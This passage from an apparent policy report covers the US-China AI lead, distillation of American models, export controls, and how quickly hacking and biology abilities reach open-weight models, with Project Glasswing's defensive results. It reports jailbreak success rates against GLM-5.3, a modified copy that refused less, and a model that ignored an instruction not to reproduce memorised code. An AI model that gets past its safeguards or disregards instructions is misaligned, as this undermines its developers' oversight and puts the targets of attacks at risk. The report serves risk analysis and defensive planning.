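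Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper in July that Kimi K3's gains came from original changes to its architecture. According to The Korea Times, Beijing called the accusations unfounded, said that many AI companies use distillation, and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly. Graylin, a technology executive writing for the Asia Society, doubts that theft or distillation explains most of China's progress, because researchers in China publish over 40% of the world's AI papers. But a company with excellent researchers can still copy. GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї* mentions a Reuters analysis of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company documents and job advertisements, which concluded that Chinese models learn from American models' answers.

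Chan's view fits the evidence best. He thinks the distillation campaigns are serious, but that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent and does not fully explain how Chinese laboratories built world-class models.

### Anthropic's plan for a longer lead

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) argues that the United States could extend its lead from several months to between 12 and 24 months by 2028. The paper regards computing power as the most important ingredient in AI. It says Chinese laboratories have the talent, energy and data but not enough chips, and have stayed close only by getting around the chip controls and distilling American models. If the United States closed both routes, the paper argues, the chip shortage would cause Chinese models to fall further behind.

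Anthropic expects the advantage to grow by itself after that. More chips allow more experiments, which lead to better training methods. As AI systems take over more of the research, the country with the better systems and more chips to run them on will improve its models faster still. A shortage of chips would also weaken distillation, because a laboratory needs substantial computing power to use the answers it collects.

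The paper recommends stricter action against smuggling, foreign data centres and sales of chipmaking equipment. Its other recommendations are for Congress to state clearly that such distillation is illegal and make it easier for American laboratories to share information about it, and for the government to promote exports of American AI.

Anthropic sells access to closed models, and Graylin puts the price of comparable Chinese ones at about a tenth of the American price. Fewer chips for Chinese companies and more government support for American exports would both help Anthropic's sales. That is a reason to check the paper's argument, and other sources support parts of it. The paper's figures for Huawei's output match those of the Council on Foreign Relations, and Epoch AI later reached a similar estimate for 2026.

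The range of 12 to 24 months is much less secure because it is Anthropic's judgement, not the result of a calculation. The paper cites an estimate that if the United States tightened the rules, it would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. Abiri's source already put the ratio at about ten in 2025, when China was only several months behind. The two estimates may treat rented chips differently, but a tenfold advantage was not enough to produce a lead of a year.

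### Do AI leads last?

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, criticized the paper in the ChinAI article *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He points out that in January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive expected AI smarter than almost all humans in 2026 or 2027, and that the decisive date has since moved to 2028. He also doubts that a lead in models quickly becomes military or economic power. Electricity took decades to change armies, and Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate even though China has large cloud companies. If AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, a few years of restrictions gain little, and they give China time and reason to build a chip industry that the United States cannot control.

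Ding concedes that AI could spread faster than earlier technologies if it speeds up its own development, but he spends little time on the possibility. His criticism is mostly about whether a longer lead would be worth having. He says little about whether the United States could get one, apart from a footnote questioning whether Anthropic, which settled a claim over pirated books for $1.5 billion, is the right company to complain about copying.

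Graylin says that the gap fell from 12–14 months to two or three while the United States kept tightening its chip controls, which suggests that the controls don't work. Both figures favour his argument. The first comes from a brief peak in the gap in spring 2024, and when he wrote two years later, Epoch AI's scores put the best Chinese model five to six months behind at its release. No one can observe how far behind China would have been without the controls, and Graylin accepts that the controls on chipmaking had a near-term effect.

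Abiri argues against the belief that countries should drop safety rules to win the race, a belief that makes sense only if the winner stays ahead. He cites Stanford figures in which the American lead in a popular ranking shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. Percentages are an imperfect measure of the lag, and the second date falls just after R1's release, when the lag was near its shortest.

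His explanation for the shrinking lead, that followers can soon repeat cheaply what the leader did at great expense, is stronger than his figures. Training a model as good as GPT-3 cost $4.6 million in 2020 and $450,000 two years later. His main example is DeepSeek, which reported spending about $6 million on training where American companies had spent around $100 million. He grants that the full development cost was probably much higher, and the US agencies add that the figure leaves out the data DeepSeek got through distillation. Anthropic responds that better methods make each chip more valuable, so the side with more chips gains more from those methods. This is true at the frontier, but a follower can still reach last year's frontier more cheaply.

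Abiri concludes that leads in AI last for months and not for decades. Anthropic could agree with that and still have its 24 months.

### The crackdown of autumn 2026

The United States has since adopted much of what Anthropic asked for. A rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that took effect on November 19 extends the chip controls to rented computing power. As The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains, a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a company with a Chinese parent more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 H100s, far too few to train a frontier model. The rule can also apply to chips already installed, and it requires licences to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand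 and Brazil.

The reported effects came quickly. Z.ai planned to release its next large model, GLM-5.5, in November but has not done so, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times that cites anonymous sources. The new rule could delay the model until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months but expects to need 12 months or more if it loses all its foreign computing power. Its next model, Kimi K4, might not appear until the middle of 2027.

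The rule was only a week old when the report appeared, so it cannot have caused Z.ai's existing delay. One source blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation at OpenAI and Anthropic, and another said such safeguards had also slowed Moonshot. This is the best evidence so far that distillation affects how fast Chinese models improve, but it consists of a few people's accounts of two companies and doesn't separate distillation from the other causes of delay.

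The companies are already adapting. Moonshot is looking for computing power in Europe and, according to one of the sources, has begun distilling models from Google and Meta instead. Safeguards at two American companies are of limited use if a third has a good model and weaker protection. In late November, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which it built on a model it already had. The company says GLM-5.4 performs like models three or four times its size.

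VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that foreign data centres already serving Chinese customers have until February 17, 2027, to get permission from BIS, which will decide case by case. Chan told VOA that the safeguards against distillation would hurt sooner than the loss of rented chips, because they affect the smaller updates between major models, while losing the chips would hurt the pretraining of the major models. He expects the gap to widen in the near term. Paul Triolo, a consultant, said 2027 would be critical for finding out whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs.

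### How long could the lag become?

The reported delays allow a rough estimate of how much the lag could grow, since it increases until the next strong Chinese model appears. If the time between major Chinese releases doubled from six months to 12, and each new model were as close to the frontier as before, the average lag would rise by three months, from six or seven to nine or ten. This is near the projection in Tom's Hardware. The lag would be longer still if new models arrived further behind. But China's overall lag depends on its fastest laboratory, and the laboratories are not equally exposed to delays. Moonshot and Alibaba rely heavily on foreign data centres, while DeepSeek and Z.ai have been working with Huawei on systems that use its chips.

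Losing all its smuggled and rented chips would set China back further, because it would roughly halve the country's computing power. If the cost of training a model of a given quality still falls by 70% a year, as it did for GPT-3, a laboratory with half the chips could train the same model about seven months later. That would put the lag at 13 or 14 months. That rate is old, though, and chips already smuggled in will keep working whatever Washington does. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) also doubts that the government's measures against distillation will frighten Chinese laboratories.

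The evidence supports a lag of nine or ten months in 2027 if the new rules hold, and perhaps a year or slightly more with very strict enforcement. A lag of 24 months would be ten months longer than any on record. It would probably require Anthropic's prediction about AI research to come true, so that the American advantage in chips compounds, and the lag so far shows no sign of that. Chinese chips are unlikely to help China catch up soon if Epoch AI is right about 2030, but Chan expects the controls to speed up their development in the long run.

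A longer lead could replace an agreement only if it lasted as long as the safety work it is meant to allow. Amodei's extra year or two would use up all of the lead that Anthropic hopes for. With a lead of nine or ten months, the United States would have to resume development before that work was done or let China catch up. A five-year pause would outlast any lead predicted in this dispute. Pursuing the lead may also harm diplomacy, since Ding warns that tighter chip controls will undermine cooperation with China, including any future scheme that uses the chips to verify an agreement.

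## How soon do dangerous abilities reach people outside the leading labs?

A longer overall lead would help defenders only if it also delayed the specific abilities that do harm, such as hacking. Estimates from 2026 put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, a shorter lag than in 2025, and using such an ability gets cheaper every month. There is too little evidence to estimate the lag in months for help with biological weapons.

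### From a private model to a home computer

An exploit is a program that uses a flaw in other software to make that software do something it should not. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish by itself, according to *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, a post by Anthropic researchers (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The table traces how that ability spread. It includes Claude Fable 5 because that model scores about the same as Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's general scale.

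| Model | Date in 2026 | Who could use it | What the developer could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, inside Anthropic | February 24 | Staff | Switch it off |
| Mythos Preview, restricted release | April 7 | Chosen defenders | Monitor use, withdraw access |
| Claude Fable 5, closed product | June 9 | Customers | Block requests, ban users, repair safeguards |
| GLM-5.3, open weights | August | Anyone with enough servers | Nothing about copies already downloaded |

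The whole process took about six months, less than three of them after the public could buy access to a closed model of that level.

While a model is private, the main dangers are theft and accidents. Once it is released as a closed product, some customers will try to misuse it, and the safeguards are imperfect. The UK government's AI Security Institute found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. But getting around safeguards has become more work. For requests about biological misuse, an expert needed ten minutes to get past the safeguards of one leading model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. The developer can also fix such a loophole once it learns of it.

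Releasing a model's weights openly removes most of its safeguards. Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained it to reject malicious tasks, according to a news report by Baptista and Chen. Only the trained refusals come with the weights, and they are weak. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques that failed against Claude to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100% of their simulated tests. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that Anthropic's researchers also made an altered copy that refused less and could still do most of its normal tasks.

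Nobody can recall a model's weights once they have been downloaded, so any safety testing that might change the decision to release them has to happen beforehand. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because of the cyber risk and gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy in Beijing, told Baptista and Chen that he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly giving safety as the reason for such a delay.

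Most people still have to rent servers to run the largest open-weight models, and the company that owns the servers might notice an attack. A model that fits on a home computer can be run without involving such a company. Models that small are quickly catching up with earlier leading models in general ability. In Epoch AI's scores, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, which has 35 billion parameters, reached about 145 in February 2026, a level OpenAI's o3 had passed ten months earlier. With each parameter compressed to four bits, a model of that size takes up about 18 gigabytes, which fits on a good gaming graphics card. Hacking ability may take longer to reach models this small.

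### How UK AISI measured the delay

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (UK AISI, July 2026) is the most careful measurement of the delay. The institute tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and looked for older closed models that performed about as well.

One part of the study used 70 tasks, each testing a particular skill. The easiest suit someone with a technical job and little knowledge of security, and the eight hardest normally require over ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. The other part used "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 computers. An attack on it has 32 steps, which UK AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each.

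On the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 performed like Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older, at every level of difficulty. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On the simulated network, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. These comparisons give the range of four to seven months. In the institute's internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the lag was six to ten months.

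The range describes only the best open-weight model. On the simulated network, V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not itself been at the cyber frontier. UK AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

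Other estimates are similar. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, estimated that open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking by 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus measured ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete 50% of the time, where length is the number of hours a human expert would need. It found that this length had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Because the lag equals the doubling time, the best open-weight models can handle tasks about half as long as the best closed models can.

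An attacker with a weaker model may be able to make up some of the difference by paying for more tokens. When Lyptus let GPT-5.3 Codex use ten million tokens per task instead of two million, the length of task it could handle rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. At the rate of progress Lyptus found, an improvement of that size would take ten months. But extra tokens don't always help. On UK AISI's network, GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled.

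### Kimi K3 and the zero out of 41

When Kimi K3 appeared in July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested its hacking ability with ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets from a known flaw towards a working exploit. The benchmark contains 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

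The difference was larger for the most severe outcome, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. Kimi K3 achieved this for none of the 41 flaws, while the leading American models averaged 20. The institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers could not have got the same results. Kimi K3's safeguards were on but did not stop it from trying to build exploits or attack the network.

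In "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. One success in ten may be enough for an attacker. UK AISI estimated that a run with GLM-5.2 costs $46, and at that price ten attempts would cost $460. A real company would be a harder target, because the simulated network has no defenders and no penalty for triggering an alarm.

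A model can be only four or five months behind on Epoch AI's broad index and still score zero on a hacking test, because the index averages many skills and some of them improve suddenly. UK AISI saw some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since its testing began when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared in April. Kimi K3's general ability matched that of American models from February and March, so a normal lag was enough to leave it at the level before that jump. There was a similar jump in 2025, when OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% on a set of hacking puzzles in August and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November, according to ABP Live's *OpenAI Says Its Next AI Models Could Create 'High' Cyber Threats*. A model only three months behind the leader that November would have been far less dangerous.

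For the same reason, a score of zero says little about how long the zero will last.

### Have open-weight models caught up since?

Open-weight models have caught up with the American models of April, but not with the latest ones. Kumari reports that in Anthropic's ExploitBench tests, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model released in August, could do what Kimi K3 had failed to do only weeks before.

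Mythos Preview's 14% is much lower than the 20 out of 41 in the joint British and American tests. The institutes may have tested stronger models or counted successes differently, so GLM-5.3's 12% should not be compared with their figure. Tests by the security firm Irregular give a better indication of the remaining gap. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 simulated attacks at least once, the firm's best result for an openly available model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical assessment. Only weeks earlier, Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* had found that Kimi K3 solved nothing in the firm's hardest task set.

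Z.ai itself advertised GLM-5.3's skill at hacking, so the claim doesn't rest only on Anthropic, a competitor with reason to make an open-weight rival look dangerous. Axios reports that in Z.ai's own tests the model scored 84.5% at finding known flaws, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and came behind only those two on ExploitBench. Epoch AI researchers Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) found in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that GLM-5.3 could compromise six recent releases of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 of computing.

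A better reason to be careful with the scores is that memory could help a model in tests built on published flaws, and Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after being told not to. Memory can't explain all of GLM-5.3's ability, because the model also found previously unreported flaws when it worked with Anthropic's researchers.

CAISI estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the leading American systems in hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a lag of six to seven months on Epoch AI's separate index of cyber abilities. Both figures are within UK AISI's range, so GLM-5.3 is not evidence that the lag is collapsing. It followed a large jump at the frontier after a normal delay.

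Developers can change the timing through how they train their models. Z.ai specifically trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws by letting it practise, while Moonshot removed material related to hacking from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* reports that the model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the precautions. It still did better than its predecessor, so the filtering slowed the growth of the ability but did not stop it. No outsider has checked these results. Even if the method works well, it gains little time unless other labs of similar ability also take precautions.

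### Biological weapons

Frontier models overtook biologists with PhDs on UK AISI's open-ended biology questions in 2024, and by late 2025 the best models scored up to 60% higher. On questions about why a laboratory experiment had gone wrong, they scored almost 90% higher.

UK AISI also tested whether this knowledge helps people without training, by asking them to write a laboratory plan for recovering a virus. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan compared with those who had only the internet (uncertainty range 2.8 to 7.9). In other internal studies, novices with access to a model succeeded at difficult laboratory tasks, and those who consulted it more were more likely to succeed. These results are evidence that models help novices, but writing a feasible plan is far easier than making a weapon. The models of 2025 also still struggled to complete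 some biological design work from beginning to end.

The evidence about Chinese models' abilities in biology is much weaker. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did, but this doesn't establish that its answers would help anyone do harm. The British biology figures are for frontier models and CAISI's finding is about refusals, so neither can be used to estimate the lag in biology. By contrast, half a dozen organisations have tested named Chinese models on hacking tasks with a clear success or failure.

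Any estimate therefore has to start from general ability. On Epoch AI's scale, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 slightly passed GPT-5 in April 2026. If knowledge of biology keeps pace with general ability, then since about spring 2026 people have been able to download a model with roughly the ability that UK AISI measured in 2025. Kimi K3's zero is a reason not to trust this inference too far. In biology, however, general ability may understate what Chinese models can do. Advice to a novice depends more on knowledge than on long chains of actions, and Chinese models are closer to the frontier in knowledge, so the lag could well be shorter than in hacking.

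Open release also removes more protection in biology than in most other fields, because American companies have put their strongest safeguards there. UK AISI found that experts could defeat the protections of open-weight models very quickly. The most promising remedy is to leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. UK AISI describes early evidence that this can work without weakening harmless abilities, but says it is unclear how precise and effective it is in practice.

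### The falling price of an ability

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At a steady rate, the cost would fall by a factor of about 3.6 in six months, so a task that cost $100 when a closed model first managed it would cost about $28. Over the four to seven months that hacking abilities take to reach open-weight models, the cost would fall by a factor of between 2.3 and 4.5.

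On hacking tasks that both models solved every time in UK AISI's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2, released four months later, cost $6.12. That is 2.5 times cheaper, close to what Epoch AI's rate predicts. The same comparison between Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, released five months apart, gives $12.50 and $0.28, a factor of 45. A full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, though V4 Pro didn't get as far into the network as Opus 4.5. All these figures use the developers' advertised prices, although UK AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers.

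Open-weight models are not always cheaper. A Security, an Israeli company, had seven models look for planted flaws in web applications, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run, at $0.81 per confirmed flaw. GLM-5.3 cost $10.49 per confirmed flaw, slightly more than the cheapest closed model, while the most expensive closed model cost $31.85. These figures leave out some of the costs of a full scan. The two Chinese models matched or beat all the others, but the test included no models from Anthropic, so it does not show that they are better than the leading American models.

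The human labour required is falling too. Kumari describes a test in which GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of the model, built an exploit from known flaws. The job took eight hours, needed 20 minutes of a person's attention and cost $20.40.

These prices matter little to a state that wants to break into one important target, since it can afford the best tools. They matter more to criminals who attack thousands of small businesses and earn little from each. The danger from these criminals can therefore keep growing as prices fall, long after an ability first becomes available without safeguards.

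### Would these abilities spread without China?

Companies outside China also publish model weights. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in 2025, Google released Gemma 4 in April 2026, and the French company Mistral publishes weights too. Dangerous abilities would still reach the public if every Chinese lab stopped publishing its weights.

Dangerous abilities would probably reach the public later without Chinese open-weight models. In Epoch AI's scores, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b was below the company's own o1, which was eight months old at the time. By the end of May 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 scored about 11 points more than gpt-oss-120b, which is roughly nine months of progress at the frontier's recent pace. The comparison is rough because American companies have stronger models that they could publish. Even so, Chinese developers have recently led in open releases. A rule against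 releasing dangerous weights would gain little time if it didn't include China, and it would also have to cover American and European developers for the delay to last.

The delay would be temporary in any case, because more companies can afford to build such a model as training gets cheaper. UK AISI expects strong safeguards on the leading systems to delay cheap, widespread misuse but not prevent it.

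Some attackers already use closed models. ABP Live mentions Anthropic's disclosure in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, its closed programming tool, for a large spying operation. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) cites a New York Times report that Boko Haram militants in Nigeria plan attacks with AI, mostly with closed models. These cases show that a closed model can do harm from the day it goes on sale. But the spying operation ran on a service that Anthropic controlled, and it ended. Nobody could have cut the group off from a model running on its own computers. Amodei similarly thinks open models may carry a higher risk, but he wants safety tests for all powerful models, including closed ones.

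Theft is harder to include in an estimate of the delay. Someone who stole the weights of an unreleased model would have its dangerous abilities before customers did, with no safeguards or monitoring. A government would probably keep the stolen model to itself to preserve its advantage, so the theft would strengthen one rival without making those abilities widely available. A longer American lead would not protect against theft and would make the weights more valuable to steal.

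## What can defenders do in the months before an ability spreads?

Hacking abilities take four to seven months to reach open-weight models. That is plenty of time to repair a web browser, but far too little to replace the equipment in a chain of supermarkets. How much the delay helps depends on what needs repairing and whether anyone starts before the ability spreads. Anthropic provided a real test in April 2026, when it gave its best hacking model to defenders first.

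### Adaptation instead of permanent control

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner argued in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that trying to keep dangerous AI away from malicious people forever would fail, because any fixed level of ability gets cheaper over time. A task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. To prevent this, a government would have to watch smaller and smaller computers. Toner compares it to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year, until inspectors have to watch anyone with a large plot of land. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* says that controls on nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and were somewhat enforceable only because the weapons depend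 on enriched uranium.

Toner would rather use the time before an ability spreads, which she calls an "adaptation buffer". During this limited period, people know what attackers will soon be able to do. UK AISI calls it preparation time. Defenders can use the new model to find weaknesses, but much of the work needs no AI at all, such as teaching power and water companies what to expect or planning how to recover from a large attack. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already recommended adaptation as a complement to controls on the models themselves. It defines adaptation as reducing the harm from an AI ability while taking the ability and its spread as given. Toner also favours modest delays in releasing new abilities openly, because they lengthen the buffer.

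Better forecasts also give defenders more time to prepare. In Toner's account, the buffer begins when people can clearly see an ability coming, which may be before any model has it. Preparation time can therefore be longer than the lag, or shorter if defenders get the new model late.

The argument holds only if the leader restricts access to the new ability, defenders get it early, and they finish their repairs before it spreads. Toner admits that defenders may not finish in time, because the buffer could be very short or the infrastructure very hard to overhaul. She is pessimistic about humanity's chances if several such threats arrive within a few years.

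### How much exposure does a lag prevent?

Suppose defenders start work on the day an ability first appears in a closed model. The ability becomes freely available L months later, and defenders need D months to repair their systems. If D is no larger than L, they finish in time. If D is larger, their systems stay open to attack for D − L months.

| Lag (L) | Exposure if repairs take 3 months | If they take 12 months | If they take 36 months |
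|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 0 | 8 months | 32 months |
| 8 months | 0 | 4 months | 28 months |
| 18 months | 0 | 0 | 18 months |

The low end of UK AISI's range for the lag in hacking is four months. CAISI's estimate of the overall lag in May 2026 is eight months. Anthropic thinks the United States could reach a lead by 2028 in a range centered on 18 months.

Browser makers can respond well within three months. In October 2026, a researcher proved that anyone could work out secret keys belonging to an Indian company that vouches for the identity of websites. According to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), Chrome blocked the affected certificates within two hours and Mozilla in under three. Some open-source projects are nearly as fast. When the security firm Trail of Bits reported eight flaws to the maintainers of aiohttp, a networking library, they fixed them all within hours (*Introducing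 Patch the Planet*, 2026). Well-run companies can also repair flaws within three months. Customers of the security testing firm Synack took an average of 63 days to repair a flaw in 2024 and 38 days in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *AI shrinks vulnerability exploitation window to hours* (2026). Companies that pay for such testing are probably quicker than most.

Repairs take longer when thousands of organisations run the software on their own machines. An Anthropic researcher reported a severe flaw in Linux, the operating system on most servers, and Linux's developers fixed the central version in mid-October. According to Hackaday, Ubuntu and Red Hat, two of the main suppliers of Linux, were still preparing their own fixes on October 31, so their customers had nothing to install yet. Twelve months is a guess at how long the slowest organisations, such as a small medical practice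 with its own records server, need.

Some equipment has no fix. Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (2026) describes a controller that runs all the refrigeration in a supermarket. Its manufacturer stopped publishing fixes in March 2026. After the security company VulnCheck published 14 flaws in the controller, the first attempted attack came an hour and 40 minutes after the flaws appeared in the US national database. French investigators also found controllers from the same product line among the equipment that saboteurs had compromised at about 700 supermarkets, an attack that France blames on Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Owners have to buy new controllers, which would take three years by an optimistic estimate. Any controller that is never replaced will stay exposed, and a longer lag would only delay the start of that exposure.

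Extending the lag from four months to eight does nothing for browsers, halves the exposure of the systems that need a year to repair, and cuts the exposure of the equipment that needs three years by only an eighth. A somewhat longer lag therefore helps most with repairs that take a little longer than the current lag.

The date defenders start work can matter more than the length of the lag. If they wait until the ability is public, they are exposed for as long as the repair takes, whatever the lag was, so the lag delays the harm but doesn't reduce it. For a repair that takes 12 months, defenders who have a four-month lag and start as soon as it begins leave the system open to attack for eight months, while defenders who have an 18-month lag but wait until the ability is public leave it open for 12.

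### What did Project Glasswing achieve?

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing, a program to give selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview. The partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Their number grew from about 50 at first to roughly 200 by early June, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026). When Claude Fable 5 went on general sale in June, Anthropic reserved a version with fewer safeguards for vetted defenders, according to its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

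GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that nearly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits, came out in August. The first partners therefore had about four months to prepare, and those who joined in June had about two. Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks told Help Net Security that an ability available to only 200 organisations "barely moves the needle for the industry". Other organisations benefited even less, because Claude Fable 5 passes many security questions to a weaker model. These safeguards hinder ordinary defenders as well as attackers, although security professionals can apply to Anthropic to have some of the restrictions lifted.

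The 200 can protect other people too if they make the software that everybody else uses. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within about a month, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model two versions earlier. Hundreds of millions of people use Firefox, and most of them get these fixes automatically.

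Open-source software did worse. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects itself and by May 22 had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who are often volunteers. The maintainers had fixed 75. Anthropic gives an average repair time of two weeks, but 455 flaws were still open, so that average presumably covers mostly the quick repairs. Some maintainers asked the company to send reports more slowly. Over three weeks that spring, businesses used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model on general sale, to fix more than 2,100 flaws in their own code. They fixed more because the people who found the flaws could also repair them.

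By November the backlog was much larger. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports a count by Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck. The project had found 37,966 possible flaws, and Anthropic's public ledger listed 5,276 that were valid and not duplicates. The ledger marked 217 of these as fixed. Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to maintainers without recording a fix, and had not yet reported the remaining 193. Recorded fixes therefore covered about 4% of the valid flaws that maintainers knew about.

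The true number of repairs is higher than 217, since Mozilla alone fixed more than that in one version of Firefox. The ledger is also incomplete. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) counted 202 fixes in it, while Anthropic's dashboard showed 421. And some entries without a fix are not dangerous. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool cURL, had examined 34 of the 45 reports he received and found that 19 described no vulnerability. Of the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude called 91.5% serious, while the maintainers called 51.3% serious.

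Even so, the head start did little for most open-source projects. Between September and November, Anthropic added 4,613 entries to the ledger and marked only 15 more as fixed. GLM-5.3 was already free to download by then, so attackers could search the same code with a comparable model. Doubling the number of fixes to match the dashboard would still leave more than nine in ten reported flaws unfixed. There are too few people to review and repair the flaws. By October, Anthropic had manually reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates, and maintainers then had to check and repair whatever it sent them. The company has since let maintainers run its scanner themselves, and in *Expanding Project Glasswing* it promises to shift its support from finding flaws towards fixing them and getting the fixes installed.

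Large companies have repaired far more. Microsoft had shipped over 5,100 security fixes in 2026 by mid-November, Hackaday reports, compared with about 100 a month the year before. Microsoft credits AI for the volume, though nobody has separated the effect of Mythos Preview from that of other models. A fix protects only the customers who install it, and attackers can study it to find the flaw. GLM-5.3 can turn a published Firefox fix into a working attack, so customers who install updates slowly may be in more danger after a fix comes out than before.

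### Attackers use only 1.4% of known flaws

Defenders don't need to repair every flaw right away, because attackers ignore most of them. Clubic reports that researchers recorded more than 100,000 flaws in 2026, over twice as many as in all of 2025, and that the share attackers exploit stayed at around 1.4%. Defenders who could identify that share could safely repair the rest later.

However, if the share of flaws that are exploited holds steady while the total grows, more flaws are exploited. By November 2026, VulnCheck had added 1,363 flaws to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities that year. Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026) gives 884 for all of 2025. Most of the increase came after June. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026) reports nearly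 500 for the first half of 2026, which leaves over 860 for the months since, about twice as many per month.

The acceleration came just as models of Mythos Preview's level became widely available, as someone worried about proliferation would expect. But the timing is weak evidence that the models caused it, because VulnCheck also detects more attacks when it sets up more decoy systems. In one case, described in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026), VulnCheck published flaws in a free medical records program, put vulnerable copies of it online in seven countries and saw the first attacks within a day. It added eight flaws in the program to its catalogue, none of which are on the US government's list.

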